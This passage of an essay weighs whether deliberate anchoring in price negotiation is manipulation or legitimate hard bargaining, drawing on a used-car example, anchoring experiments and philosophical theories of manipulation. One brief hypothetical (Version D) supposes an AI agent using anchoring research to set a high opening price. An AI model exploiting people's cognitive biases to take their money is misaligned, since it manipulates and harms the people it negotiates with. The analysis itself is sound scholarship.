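# Deliberate Anchoring in Negotiation: Manipulation or Legitimate Hard Bargaining?

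## Anchoring, hard bargaining and the disputed case

Anchoring is the tendency of an early number to pull a person's final judgment towards it. In a negotiation, this number, called the anchor, is usually the first offer either side makes. A seller who opens high tends to get a higher price than if they had opened modestly, and the buyer often does not notice why. Teachers of negotiation have based practical advice on this effect. The advice raises the ethical question of whether someone who chooses an opening offer for its pull on the other person's judgment is manipulating that person or only bargaining hard.

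The St. Louis Fed's *The Anchoring Effect* (2021), a lesson for consumers, classes anchoring as a cognitive bias, meaning a systematic error in thinking. A negotiator who anchors on purpose therefore hopes to gain from the other party's error. Yet the method is simply to ask for a lot of money, which sellers did long before psychologists studied the effect.

### The used-car sale

A man is selling a used car, and a woman has come to look at it. He would accept as little as $6,000, and she would pay up to $9,000. Neither knows the other's limit or is sure what a car of this age and mileage usually sells for.

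The two limits are reservation prices, the worst price at which each party would still make the deal. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, a teaching handout from MIT, defines a party's reservation price as the point at which the best alternative to an agreement becomes preferable to carrying on. The range between the two reservation prices is the bargaining range, and its size in dollars is the surplus, here $9,000 − $6,000 = $3,000. Any price inside the range leaves both people better off than no sale, so the price determines only how they divide the $3,000. Lawyers and economists call such an issue purely distributive. Ben-Shahar (2009) points out in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* that no single price is the most efficient for the two parties jointly, and that the price they would choose depends on their relative bargaining strength.

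Suppose he opens at $8,000. She answers with $6,200, they go back and forth, and they settle at $7,000.

Now run the sale again with one change: he opens at $10,000. She thinks the figure steep. But with $10,000 in her mind she finds herself noticing the new tires and the clean interior, and she answers with $7,000 where before she had answered with $6,200. This time they settle at $7,800. The strength of the pull is the change in the final price divided by the change in the opening offer:

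pull = ($7,800 − $7,000) / ($10,000 − $8,000) = 800 / 2,000 = 0.4

A pull of 0 would mean that the opening made no difference to the price, and a pull of 1 that the price followed the opening dollar for dollar. The measure comes from laboratory work on estimates. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman first had one group estimate uncertain quantities with no anchor. They then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as low and high anchors, and asked other people whether the true value lay above or below the anchor before asking for their own estimate. The difference between the estimates given after the high and low anchors, divided by the difference between the anchors themselves, measures how strongly the anchors affected people's judgments.

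In the car sale, the gap reappears as money:

| Opening offer | Final price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $7,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| $10,000 | $7,800 | $1,800 | $1,200 | $3,000 |

The higher opening price moves $800 from the buyer to the seller and creates no new value. The buyer's share of the surplus drops from two thirds to two fifths. She is still better off than if she had walked away, so any complaint she has must rest on something else.

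The 0.4 is invented, and it could not hold for every opening. If it did, the seller could ask $13,000 and collect the buyer's limit of $9,000, but real buyers get angry and leave. In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025) pooled 90 studies and found that higher first offers went with higher final prices (a correlation of 0.62), but also that ambitious first offers led to fewer deals. So the seller who opens at $10,000 risks losing the sale.

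The arithmetic also doesn't show why the price moved. De Haan and Linde (2022), in *Adversarial anchoring in bargaining*, note that a high opening can carry information. The buyer may infer that the seller values the car highly, or that he is stubborn and will let the sale collapse. If she raises her counteroffer for those reasons, she is reasoning from evidence, perhaps well, and the ratio would still be 0.4. To isolate the moral question, suppose the whole $800 comes from anchoring proper. The seller, the car and his $6,000 limit are the same in both runs, and she draws no conclusions about his character or alternatives from the opening figure, which only shifts her sense of a fair price.

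### Four ways to arrive at $10,000

A seller can come to ask $10,000 for quite different reasons, and a moral verdict may depend on which of them is his.

- Version A: The seller opens high from habit. His father always asked for more than he expected to get, and he does the same. He has never heard of anchoring.
- Version B: The seller has read about the research on anchoring. He picks $10,000 because he expects it to pull the buyer's idea of a fair price upwards. The buyer has never heard of the effect.
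- Version C: As in B, except that the seller adds a false claim: two cars just like this one, he tells her, sold nearby last month for over $10,000.
- Version D: The seller leaves the opening figure to an AI agent that knows the research on anchoring, and the agent sets it at $10,000.

If the buyer pays $7,800 in all four versions, she pays $800 more in each than she would have after an $8,000 opening. The size of the harm therefore cannot explain why anyone would judge the versions differently.

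Version B is deliberate anchoring in its plain form, an opening offer chosen for its expected pull on the other negotiator. A diligent reader of negotiation advice would make such an offer. De Haan and Linde call a low opening offer the most basic advice that buyers receive, and they cite business schools and magazines that recommend aggressive openings and give anchoring as the reason. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School tells readers who know a great deal about the item for sale to open aggressively and expect the offer to anchor the discussion in their favour. According to the same guidance, anchors have little force when both sides have a good idea of the bargaining range, as a supplier and a long-standing customer with open books might. They have much more force between two strangers unsure what a used car is worth. The programme's *The Anchoring Effect and How it Can Impact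 Your Negotiation* uses the first price quoted for a used car as its example of a number that becomes the benchmark for everything after it.

Harvard also advises the recipient of an anchor to recognize the move, say clearly that the figure is unacceptable, and only then name her own. A counteroffer without that step suggests that $10,000 was reasonable. The buyer in version B hasn't read this advice, and the seller is relying on that, or at least on her not remembering it while she looks the car over.

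Version D already has counterparts in the car trade. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) reported on a customer who believed he had outbargained a salesman but had been dealing with an AI, which overpaid him. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer*, described a dealer that revoked its chatbot's offer to buy back a car because the offer was too good. In both stories, the software erred in the customer's favour. An agent that had learned the anchoring literature and applied it competently would be different, and would also complicate the question of blame. The seller in version D is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent negotiates, and he may know no more about anchoring than the seller who opens high from habit. The knowledge is in the software, and philosophers disagree about whether software can have the kind of intention that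 some accounts of manipulation require.

### Why the dispute is about version B

The seller in version B does little of what people usually object to in car sellers. He doesn't lie, because an asking price is a proposal and he would gladly sell at $10,000. In version C the seller lies by inventing comparable sales, and anyone who thinks that is wrong can condemn it without holding any view on anchoring.

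The seller doesn't threaten the buyer either. A threat makes one of a person's options worse in order to push her towards another, but this buyer can go home no worse off than when she arrived. Suppose he also hides nothing about the car, having shown her the service record and answered every question truthfully. He doesn't reveal his $6,000 limit, but she doesn't reveal her $9,000 limit, and the seller who opens high from habit doesn't reveal his either. The only other thing he withholds is why he chose his opening price.

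Negotiation teachers draw similar lines. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *10 hardball tactics in negotiation* repeats a list from the book *Beyond Winning* by Robert Mnookin, Scott Peppet and Andrew Tulumello. The list begins with extreme demands followed by small, slow concessions, perhaps the most common hard-bargaining tactic. Lying is listed separately, alongside bluffing and puffing, and so are threats. But the list is a poor guide to what is allowed, because it groups personal insults and lies with high demands as hardball tactics. For "hard bargaining" to work as a defence, it must mean pressing for the largest share of the surplus by tactics that the practice of negotiation is thought to allow. The dispute is over whether deliberate anchoring is one of those tactics, and calling it hard bargaining does not prove that it is. The Harvard teachers show some unease about a related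 tactic. In *Using the Anchoring Heuristic to Make Impactful First Offers*, they recommend suggesting that one's opening offer is already a concession, then tell readers to keep their own ethical code at the forefront.

In version B, the seller tells no lies, makes no threats and hides no defects, but he knows the buyer has a bias she is unaware of, and he means to profit from it. A seller who made the same opening offer out of habit would say the same words and get the same price from her. If only the first seller wrongs her, the difference must lie in what he knows and intends. Anyone who thinks a seller's private reasons cannot matter must treat the two alike, and so must either clear them both or condemn a great deal of ordinary haggling.

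### Is it manipulation, and is it wrong?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) separates two questions that people tend to conflate when arguing about sales tactics: which forms of influence are manipulative (the identification question), and whether, when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question).

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually think is wrong. Version B seems to fit this definition, since the seller neither forces the buyer nor gives her evidence about the car. But dressing well for a job interview also sways people without giving them much of a reason, and few would call that manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling such cases apart, including whether the influence is hidden, whether it leads the person into a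 mistake and whether it applies pressure, but they have not agreed on one.

Hardly any philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong. The encyclopedia's counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. Two weaker positions have more support. One is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed. On this view, a seller who needed the extra $800 for urgent medical treatment might be justified in manipulating the buyer, but would still have had a reason to get the money another way if he could. The other position is that manipulation is *prima facie* wrong, meaning that there is a presumption against it, which in some settings does not apply at all. The standard illustration is misdirection in games and athletic contests. A footballer who feints left and runs right has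 no moral reason to avoid the feint, even if he could get past the defender without it. The philosopher Marcia Baron combines the two positions, holding that the presumption sometimes fails and, where it holds, can still be outweighed.

Someone can therefore call version B manipulation and still think it perfectly acceptable, because haggling over a car is enough like a game. Someone else can deny that it is manipulation and still object to it, say because it is unfair to profit from the buyer's ignorance. Loose use of the word "manipulation" obscures these options. *Bargaining and Compromise* (Luban, 1985) describes a popular picture of negotiation as manipulative technique for getting what you want in a hostile world. People who hold that picture would readily call version B manipulation without meaning it as criticism.

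There are two positions on version B. Critics hold that the seller gets his extra $800 by exploiting a flaw in the buyer's judgment, without giving her any reason to think the car is worth more. She cannot correct for the flaw because she does not know about it, and he is counting on that.

Defenders of deliberate anchoring argue that an opening offer is made openly, and that the buyer can refuse it, counter with a low figure, or walk away. They also argue that anyone who haggles over a car knows the other side wants the best price it can get, and that buyers are responsible for guarding their own judgment.

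## Experiments on how an opening offer moves people and whether they notice

Critics of the used-car sale assume that the buyer could not have corrected for the anchor, while its defenders assume that she could. Psychologists and economists have been testing these assumptions for half a century, mostly on students.

The best-known experiment had nothing to do with bargaining. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. The subjects then gave their own estimates. The median was 25 percent in a group that started from 10, and 45 percent in a group that started from 65. On the measure used for the car sale,

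pull = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

The subjects had watched the wheel spin and had no reason to treat its number as evidence. Paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect. According to *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter, twenty participants are enough to demonstrate the effect reliably in a classroom.

### Five routes from an opening offer to a price

In the first route, which the car example set aside, the buyer takes a high opening offer as evidence about the car or the seller. The offer then influences her through her reasons, even if she draws the wrong conclusion. There is some evidence that people reason this way. Petrowsky and colleagues had 1,052 people play the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant, with a limit of $25 million, and showed each an opening offer of $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers. They also made the seller look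 more powerful, and that impression statistically accounted for part of the rise. However, the researchers asked about power only after the bargaining, so some buyers may have judged the seller powerful to explain to themselves what they had already offered.

Tversky and Kahneman favoured a different explanation, insufficient adjustment. The buyer starts from $10,000, thinks "less than that", moves down and stops too early. In one version, which *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) includes in its survey of theories, people stop as soon as they reach a figure that seems plausible. But if she thinks any counteroffer from $6,000 to $7,000 is plausible, she will stop at $7,000 whether she started from $8,000 or $10,000, and the seller gains nothing by asking for more. The higher opening helps the seller only if she runs out of patience on the way down or her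 idea of what is plausible has itself shifted. Her counteroffer then depends partly on her search for a sensible figure, and partly on the starting point and her patience, neither of which is a fact about the car.

Selective recall could explain how the plausible range shifts. The negotiation psychologist Adam Galinsky describes it in HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*. A high list price drew estate agents' attention to a house's spacious rooms or new roof and away from its small yard or old furnace. Mechanics given a low figure for a car focused on its worn belts and ailing clutch rather than its low mileage. The same thing happens when the buyer in the example starts noticing the new tires. She does weigh reasons, and each may be true and relevant, but the anchor has affected which ones come to mind. Selective recall is hard to classify because the anchor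 bypasses her reasoning when it affects what she recalls, then influences her through that reasoning when she weighs it.

A fourth possibility is that the anchor changes how dollar figures feel to her without changing her beliefs about the car. After she has thought about $10,000, $7,000 sounds modest, just as a suitcase feels light after a heavier one. Psychologists call this scale distortion, and of the five possibilities it is the clearest case of influence that bypasses reasons. Schaerer, Loschelder and Swaab report something similar in *Bargaining zone distortion in negotiations*. Negotiators who held several alternative offers instead of one perceived both their own and their opponent's reservation price as lower, and made lower demands, even though more alternatives should have helped them.

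The last route needs no change in anyone's judgment. Suppose the buyer counters with $6,200 whatever the seller asks, and the two of them then split the difference, as people often do:

- After an $8,000 opening: ($8,000 + $6,200) / 2 = $7,100
- After a $10,000 opening: ($10,000 + $6,200) / 2 = $8,100

The pull is $1,000 / $2,000 = 0.5, more than the 0.4 in the original example, although her idea of what the car is worth has not changed. She is following a convention about fair dealing that she could state if asked. The convention gives her a reason, though not a very good one, since the seller can shift the midpoint just by asking for more. A buyer who sees this and wants to end at $7,000 can shift the midpoint back by answering $10,000 with $4,000.

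A correlation between opening offers and final prices is therefore weak evidence of anchoring, because all five routes produce such a correlation. In at least two of them, the buyer is acting on reasons she could defend.

### First offers in laboratory negotiations

*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which the party that made the first offer, whether buyer or seller, got the better price. First offers also strongly predicted the final settlement. The advantage disappeared when the other negotiator focused on the opponent's alternatives, the opponent's limit, or their own target.

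This fits selective recall well. A buyer who asks herself what the seller will do with the car if she doesn't buy it recalls facts that count against a price of $10,000. It also means that a person can resist an anchor with a fairly simple exercise and without unusual willpower, but she has to know the exercise or happen upon it.

Petrowsky and colleagues pooled the research and found that making the first offer gave an average advantage of 0.42 standard deviations. Journals tend to publish positive results, though, and estimates that correct for this ranged from 0.32 to slightly below zero. The correlation between the size of the opening offer and the final price held up better, falling from 0.62 to 0.37 under the most severe correction that produced an estimate. Nearly all of this evidence (366 of 374 measured effects) came from written scenarios, laboratory bargaining or classroom exercises,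 and only 11 of the 90 studies measured any mechanism. It is fairly safe to say that higher opening offers go with higher prices when a deal is struck, but there is much less evidence that anchoring itself is the cause.

Petrowsky and colleagues tried to fill that gap by asking their buyers about eight possible mechanisms. In their abstract, they attribute the rise in counteroffers to selective recall. Yet buyers who faced higher openings reported thinking *less* about the plant's good points, and felt more strongly that they had moved far enough away from the seller's figure. The researchers guess that a demand for $36 million may have annoyed people too much for them to admire the plant, and that a buyer who has come down by many millions may feel he has adjusted enough even when he has not. If buyers were simply unable to observe these processes in themselves, the researchers point out,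 the questionnaires should have shown no relationship rather than a reversed one.

### When the number comes from an opponent

Unlike the wheel of fortune, a seller has a stake in the buyer's answer, and a sensible buyer knows it. She might discount his figure for that reason, or resent the attempt to steer her and offer less than she otherwise would have. De Haan and Linde tested whether an anchor still works when it comes from someone with a motive to mislead, using a design that separates anchoring from the information an offer may carry.

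The experiment took place at Maastricht University in 2018 and 2019, with 462 participants in groups of three. In each group, a Producer made a good at a cost between 200 and 600 points, which only she knew. Two Retailers ran a shop together and could resell the good for between 600 and 1,100 points, but the Producer did not know the exact resale price. She made one price offer, which Retailer 1 accepted or rejected. If he rejected it, all three earned nothing. If he accepted, the two Retailers split their profit equally. The points converted into cash.

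In four of the five versions, the Producer first had to say whether she would ask for more or less than a certain number between 0 and 1,100. In the fifth, a baseline, she just named her price. The four versions differed only in where the number came from, and everyone knew the rules. In the first, a random procedure supplied it. In the second, Retailer 2 chose it before learning the retail price. He wanted the Producer to set a low price as much as Retailer 1 did, but he had no private information to give away and no say in whether to accept her price, and Retailer 1 never saw the number. The Producer could therefore learn nothing from it about the good's value or how tough Retailer 1 would be. In the third, Retailer 2 chose the number after learning the retail price. In the fourth, which comes closest to a real opening offer, Retailer 1 chose it himself, also knowing the retail price.

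De Haan and Linde expected wariness to weaken the pull when an interested person chose the number. It did not. The pulls below come from their regression, which allows for the Producer's costs:

| Who set the number | Did that person know the retail price? | Producers | Pull on the asking price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | – | 32 | 0.22 |
| Retailer 2 | No | 28 | 0.43 |
| Retailer 2 | Yes | 31 | 0.33 |
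| Retailer 1, the counterpart | Yes | 31 | 0.31 |

Each of the four pulls differs reliably from zero, and none differs reliably from the others. If Producers had treated the numbers as evidence, the pull should have grown as the sender knew more and mattered more, but there is no sign that it did. Treating them as evidence would also have been a mistake, because informed Retailers chose numbers that had no reliable relation to the retail price (correlations of 0.11 and 0.19).

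The experiment found "no reliable difference" between the pull of a counterpart's number and that of a random draw, but it had only about thirty Producers in each version. A rough 95 percent interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 0.19 weaker to 0.37 stronger for the counterpart's number. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a counterpart's number still influences people, but poor evidence that they don't discount it at all.

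A second part of the study strengthens the case for anchoring proper. After the bargaining, everyone answered three factual questions, such as the distance in kilometres from Oxford to Cambridge, each after comparing the answer with a random number. The pull across all the answers was about 0.37, almost the same as on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. De Haan and Linde then estimated how prone each person was to anchoring on these questions, and found that the more prone people had also been easier to move in the bargaining. Leaving out 11 Producers with extreme scores, the bargaining pull was about 0.30 for someone with a score of 0 on the factual questions and about 0.41 for someone with a score of 1. A score based on three answers is noisy, but ranking people instead of using the raw scores gave the same result. A general susceptibility to numbers would explain both effects. If Producers were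 moved only because they drew shrewd conclusions about their opponents, it is hard to see why the same people would also be more swayed by random numbers on factual questions.

Retailers who could send a number to the Producer they were bargaining with gained no clear advantage. They earned 39 points on average, against 35 in the baseline, a difference well within chance, and the prices Producers asked were no lower. De Haan and Linde conclude that the Retailers did not realize what they could do with their numbers. People without instruction largely wasted the chance to anchor, which bears on the difference between a seller who opens by habit and one who has read the research.

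In *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014), Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach taught some buyers to anchor deliberately. Students at an Israeli business school negotiated the sale of a pharmaceutical plant face to face. The seller could get 17 million shekels elsewhere and the buyer could build a new plant for 25 million, so the surplus was 8 million. Some buyers received a short lesson in what the researchers called the anchoring tactic, which was to make an extreme first offer, or to respond with the same extreme figure if the seller went first. Other buyers received only encouragement to do their best, or nothing. The sellers received no advice. The roles were reversed from the car sale, with the buyer anchoring instead of the seller.

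First offers averaged 17.9 million in the pairs with a trained buyer, against 25.3 million in the pairs where the buyer was only trying hard. The plant then sold for 19.9 million instead of 21.5 million, a shift of about a fifth of the surplus. The price therefore fell by about 0.22 million for each million by which the first offer was lower. Sellers who faced a trained buyer were less willing to deal with the same buyer again (3.6 on a five-point scale, against 4.2), but the tactic had no further effect on their attitude once the researchers accounted for the lower price. The results give no sign that the sellers felt tricked. However, the researchers did not ask whether the sellers had recognized the tactic, so the results cannot show whether sellers who recognized it would have minded.

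In a second experiment, negotiators had many possible partners and limited time. The same tactic made negotiations longer, caused more of them to fail, and lowered the total profit of those who used it. A dealer with a busy lot has more to lose from the tactic than a seller with one car and a free afternoon.

All these participants were beginners. De Haan and Linde cite work by other economists in which anchoring faded among experienced traders, and an older pooled analysis in which experience only slightly weakened the effect of opening offers. They point out that in house and car sales, an experienced seller often faces an inexperienced buyer, roughly as in the example.

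### Do people notice?

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) studied whether experienced estate agents notice the influence of a listing price. As Wilson and colleagues describe the study, the agents received a packet of information about a local house and estimated its appraised value. The packets differed in the listing price, and agents who saw a lower one gave lower appraisals. When asked what had guided them, only about one agent in ten put the listing price among the three main considerations.

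The agents may not have noticed that the listing price influenced them, or they may have noticed but thought it unprofessional to admit, since an appraiser is supposed to judge the house and not its asking price. A listing price is also real evidence, because owners don't pick it at random, so the agents may have been right to use it and mistaken only in thinking they hadn't.

Later studies of property professionals have had mixed results. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports a very large pull of 0.67 among agents. Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates on Appraisal Judgment*, gave appraisers an earlier valuation by an anonymous expert and found a difference in the expected direction, but it was too small to distinguish from chance. Perhaps appraisers guard against another appraiser's opinion more than agents guard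 against a price.

Wilson and colleagues tested awareness more directly by warning people. They asked 408 students how many physicians the local phone book listed, a subject none of them claimed to know much about. Those who saw no anchor guessed 219 on average. The rest copied down an identification number and said whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians. Some also read a warning that a number in one's head can contaminate later answers, and a request not to let this happen. The most explicit warning said that large numbers push estimates up and that the identification number might do so.

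Every group that saw the anchor guessed significantly higher than the group that did not. Some students read a warning that large numbers push estimates up before they compared the anchor with the number of physicians, and they still averaged between 487 and 539. The warnings did have some effect, since students who had read the false claim that large numbers push estimates *down* averaged 641. People were evidently trying to correct in whichever direction the warning implied. Students who got the warning only after answering lowered their first estimates, but not enough to correct for the anchor.

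Trying to resist an anchor is not enough. Wilson and colleagues argue that to undo a bias, a person must know that it has occurred, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust the answer. The warnings supplied everything except the size. A buyer who knows that a $10,000 anchor has raised her idea of a fair price still can't tell whether it did so by $100 or $1,500.

The students thought the anchor had affected other people more than themselves. They rated its effect on themselves at an average of 5.2, on a scale where 5 meant no effect. Even those who said the number had not affected them guessed 365, well above the 219 guessed by students who never saw it. The warnings changed the students' beliefs about its effect on other people but hardly changed their beliefs about its effect on themselves.

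Knowledge of the subject was a better defence. In an earlier experiment in the same series, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the United Nations were not influenced by an arbitrary number when they estimated how many member countries it had. Half an hour with a price guide would probably protect the car buyer better than a lecture on cognitive bias.

Wilson's anchors were arbitrary numbers, and nobody stood to gain from them. Thorsteinson (2021), in *Knowledge of precise offers as a negotiating tactic does not reduce its effect on counteroffers*, examined how people respond to an offer when they suspect that its precision is a tactic. An offer of $39,982 tends to draw a smaller counteroffer than one of $40,000, apparently because an exact figure looks like the product of careful work. Thorsteinson asked 292 online participants to imagine that an employer had offered them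 a first job at one of these two salaries. For some of those offered $39,982, the scenario added that companies use overly precise offers to keep counteroffers down and that the participant suspected this company of doing so.

| Offer | Share who would negotiate | Average counteroffer |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 29% | $46,416 |
| $39,982 | 40% | $43,800 |
| $39,982, with the tactic disclosed | 57% | $43,372 |

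Disclosure made people more willing to bargain but did not change the amount they would ask for. In a further experiment, Thorsteinson strengthened the disclosure by explaining how the tactic works and telling some participants that a friend inside the company had been told to use it. Across all three of his experiments, the exact figure still lowered counteroffers.

Disclosure therefore gave people a reason to object without freeing them from the effect. This is limited evidence, because the job was imaginary and precision is a different tactic from asking for a lot. Researchers also disagree about how precision works. Thorsteinson cites an experiment in which an exact price moved people only when it came from a human retailer and not from a computer, as if they were inferring what the retailer knew. In *Reference Dependent Prices*, Kimbrough, Porter and Schneider (2020) found nearly the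 opposite in bargaining for money. The effect was absent when people could use offers as signals and returned when a random device generated the offers. Kimbrough and colleagues consider this a strong refutation of the signalling explanation.

These experiments partly support the defenders' claim that a buyer can guard her own judgment. She can do so by learning prices and thinking about the seller's alternatives. But knowing that anchoring exists, or even that this seller is using it on her, seems to protect her much less than she would expect.

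### Whether anchoring is a mistake

Falk Lieder and colleagues argued in 2018 that anchoring can be a reasonable use of limited thinking time, even though the word "bias" implies that the buyer is making a mistake. They treat the point at which someone stops adjusting from the anchor as a sensible decision. The abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty*, part of the original research, had already described adjustment from an anchor and similar shortcuts as "highly economical and usually effective", while adding that they lead to predictable errors.

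In a simplified version of the argument, the buyer would settle on $7,000 as a fair price if she could think forever. She starts from the seller's figure, and each step of thought halves the remaining distance to $7,000. The pull is the share of the original distance left after n steps, or (1/2)ⁿ. Two steps take her from $10,000 to $7,750, or from $8,000 to $7,250. A $2,000 difference in the seller's figure therefore leaves a $500 difference in her estimate, so the pull is $500 / $2,000 = 0.25.

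She cannot tell how far off she is, or she would go straight to the answer, but suppose that starting figures are usually off by about $2,000. Her first step then removes $1,000 of error, the second $500 and the third $250. If she values the time and effort of each step at $300, she should stop after two and accept a pull of 0.25. On this account, some bias remains because removing it would take more effort than it is worth.

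If that is right, people should adjust further when accuracy pays better. In early experiments, however, payoffs made no difference to Tversky and Kahneman's subjects, and a prize for the most accurate answer left the anchoring effect intact in a study by Wilson and colleagues, although students competing for it believed they were less affected than others. These incentives were weak. A single $50 prize among several dozen students gives each of them little reason to think further, and the stakes in both experiments were far lower than in buying a car.

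This defense of the seller has a more serious problem. The buyer's two steps are sensible only if starting figures are off by about $2,000, and a seller who picks his figure for its pull can make that assumption false. If the buyer knew that sellers usually open $3,000 too high, she ought to take the third step, which would remove $375 of error at a cost of $300 and cut the pull to 0.125. De Haan and Linde's Producers were in a similar position. They knew when someone with a stake in the outcome had chosen their number, but they did not detectably adjust further because of it. So thinking habits can be reasonable in general and still leave a person vulnerable to someone who knows about them.

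None of these designs can show that the seller wrongs the buyer. A random draw moved the Producers in Maastricht, with a pull of 0.22, without wronging any of them. A larger pull would not in itself be worse. An honest mechanic who told the buyer that the car was worth $9,000 might well shift her estimate further than any opening offer could, and she would probably be grateful.

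## What philosophical accounts of manipulation say about deliberate anchoring

Philosophers who write about manipulation rarely discuss prices, but two of them have taken up anchoring, and they seem to disagree. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, counts it as manipulation to set a high asking price as a cognitive anchor to draw a higher offer. Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, asks what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong, and thinks that some anchoring wrongs nobody. In one of her cases, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters and ties, so that the high suit prices make him willing to pay more for the rest. Gibert's intuition is that the saleswoman does nothing wrong. Parmer (2024) retells the case in *Manipulation in Work and Play*.

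Both could be right, because manipulation isn't necessarily wrong. But almost every philosopher who has defined manipulation has defined it differently. The seller in version B, who picks $10,000 for its effect on the buyer's judgment, fits some of these definitions much better than others.

### Does the anchor bypass her reason?

According to Cohen, the most popular account goes back to Lawrence Stern, who in 1974 described manipulation as subverting or bypassing another person's rational or moral capacities.

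In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) illustrates literal bypassing with a story by Alfred Mele. A dean wants an academic named Beth to work harder and hires psychologists, who brainwash her into loving work. Beth's own reasoning plays no part in the change. The buyer in version B, by contrast, looks the car over, thinks about what she can afford, settles on a counteroffer and could go home at any point. If manipulation means bypassing a person's reasoning altogether, the seller does not manipulate her.

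This standard is too weak because almost everyone meets it. The seller in version C, who invents two comparable sales, also works through the buyer's reasoning, by giving the buyer false information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection with the examples of guilt trips and gaslighting, neither of which stops the victim from deliberating.

A looser standard would require only that some step of the influence bypass the buyer's weighing of reasons. Under that standard, the verdict on version B depends on how anchoring works. Scale distortion meets the standard, and selective recall meets it in part. The standard isn't met if the buyer takes the price as evidence or splits the difference, because she then acts on her reasons throughout.

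However, the looser standard also covers much innocent behaviour, such as Cohen's examples of smiling at a clerk and dressing well for a job interview. He adds that much of what we communicate depends on tone. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a taunt, and the listener can tell which from the speaker's tone, without any argument. If communicating through tone counted as bypassing, all speech would be manipulation.

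Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, offers two ways to exclude such cases, using the example of a man who wears cologne on a date, hoping his date will feel attracted to him without reflecting on why. Todd suggests that people hesitate to call this manipulation partly because the man has only a general idea of what people like and no special knowledge of her psychology. The same could be said of the seller in version B, who knows what the research found about people in general but nothing about this buyer. This is a weak excuse, because a trick that works on nearly everyone affects each person no less than a trick tailored to them. Todd's other suggestion is that people who go on dates know and accept that such things happen. This argument from convention would need separate support in the case of haggling.

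### What exactly is hidden?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, quotes their explanation that the target is not consciously aware of how someone is influencing her and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision.

In version B, the seller's offer is in the open, and so is his aim, since any buyer assumes that he wants as much as he can get. He doesn't tell the buyer why he is asking $10,000 rather than $8,000, although she may well guess that he has padded the figure. But she is unaware that the figure raises her idea of a fair price even when she dismisses it as too high.

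Some philosophers think the secrecy in manipulation concerns the manipulator's intentions. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions different from their real ones. The seller in version B hardly does this, because he would be delighted to get $10,000. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the method obscure the intentions and make them deniable. Version B fits this fairly well, because if the buyer accused the seller of trying to influence her thinking, he could answer that he had asked for what he hoped to get, and nobody could prove otherwise.

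If a hidden mechanism is enough for manipulation, version B is manipulation. Northcraft and Neale's study of estate agents suggests that the buyer couldn't easily detect the influence even if she looked for it. But the mechanism is just as hidden in version A, where the seller opens high from habit. Klenk notes that unnoticed influence is not sufficient for manipulation, since a patient may not notice what a nurse does during an operation, and suggests that a manipulator must hide the influence on purpose. The seller in version B doesn't exactly hide anything. He relies on the buyer's ignorance, which he did not cause and does not want to correct. Supporters of the hidden-influence view would have to count that as hiding to call him manipulative without saying the same of the seller in version A.

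Alan Strudler (2005) proposed a more demanding test. He holds that someone manipulates a person if they change that person's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. This test is hard to apply to anchoring, because warnings seem to remove only part of an anchor's effect. Suppose a full explanation would have cut the seller's gain from $800 to $500. Then only $300 of the gain depended on the buyer's ignorance, and the other $500 falls outside Strudler's description. By this test, exploiting a bias would be less manipulative the harder the bias is to resist, which seems backwards.

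Strudler has two replies. First, he offers a sufficient condition for manipulation, not a complete definition, so a seller who doesn't meet it may still be a manipulator. Second, a buyer who has read about anchoring knows that it happens, but she isn't aware of the chain of events in her own case because she can't observe the seller's number raising her estimate.

The usual objection to hidden-influence accounts is that much manipulation is overt. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone hides neither his goal nor his method. Klenk borrows a case from Gorin in which two colleagues compete for a promotion, and one openly drinks in front of the other, a recovering alcoholic, to cause a relapse. Klenk also finds it odd that manipulation should vanish when the target sees through it. Suppose the seller makes the same $10,000 offer to two women, and one of them recognizes the tactic. On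 the hidden-influence view, he has manipulated only the woman who didn't recognize it, although he did the same thing to both. The view could be weakened to cover *attempts* at hidden influence, but Susser and colleagues reject that change.

Nagging is a problem for the definition, but it does little to defend the seller. Even if some manipulation is overt, hidden influence could be another kind, and he could still be guilty of it. The example of the interview suit helps him more. An interviewer may not know how much a good suit has swayed her, and she would find it hard to work out, yet most people consider wearing one appropriate. If hidden influence is harmless there, version B can't be wrong only because its influence is hidden.

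### Reasoning that goes astray

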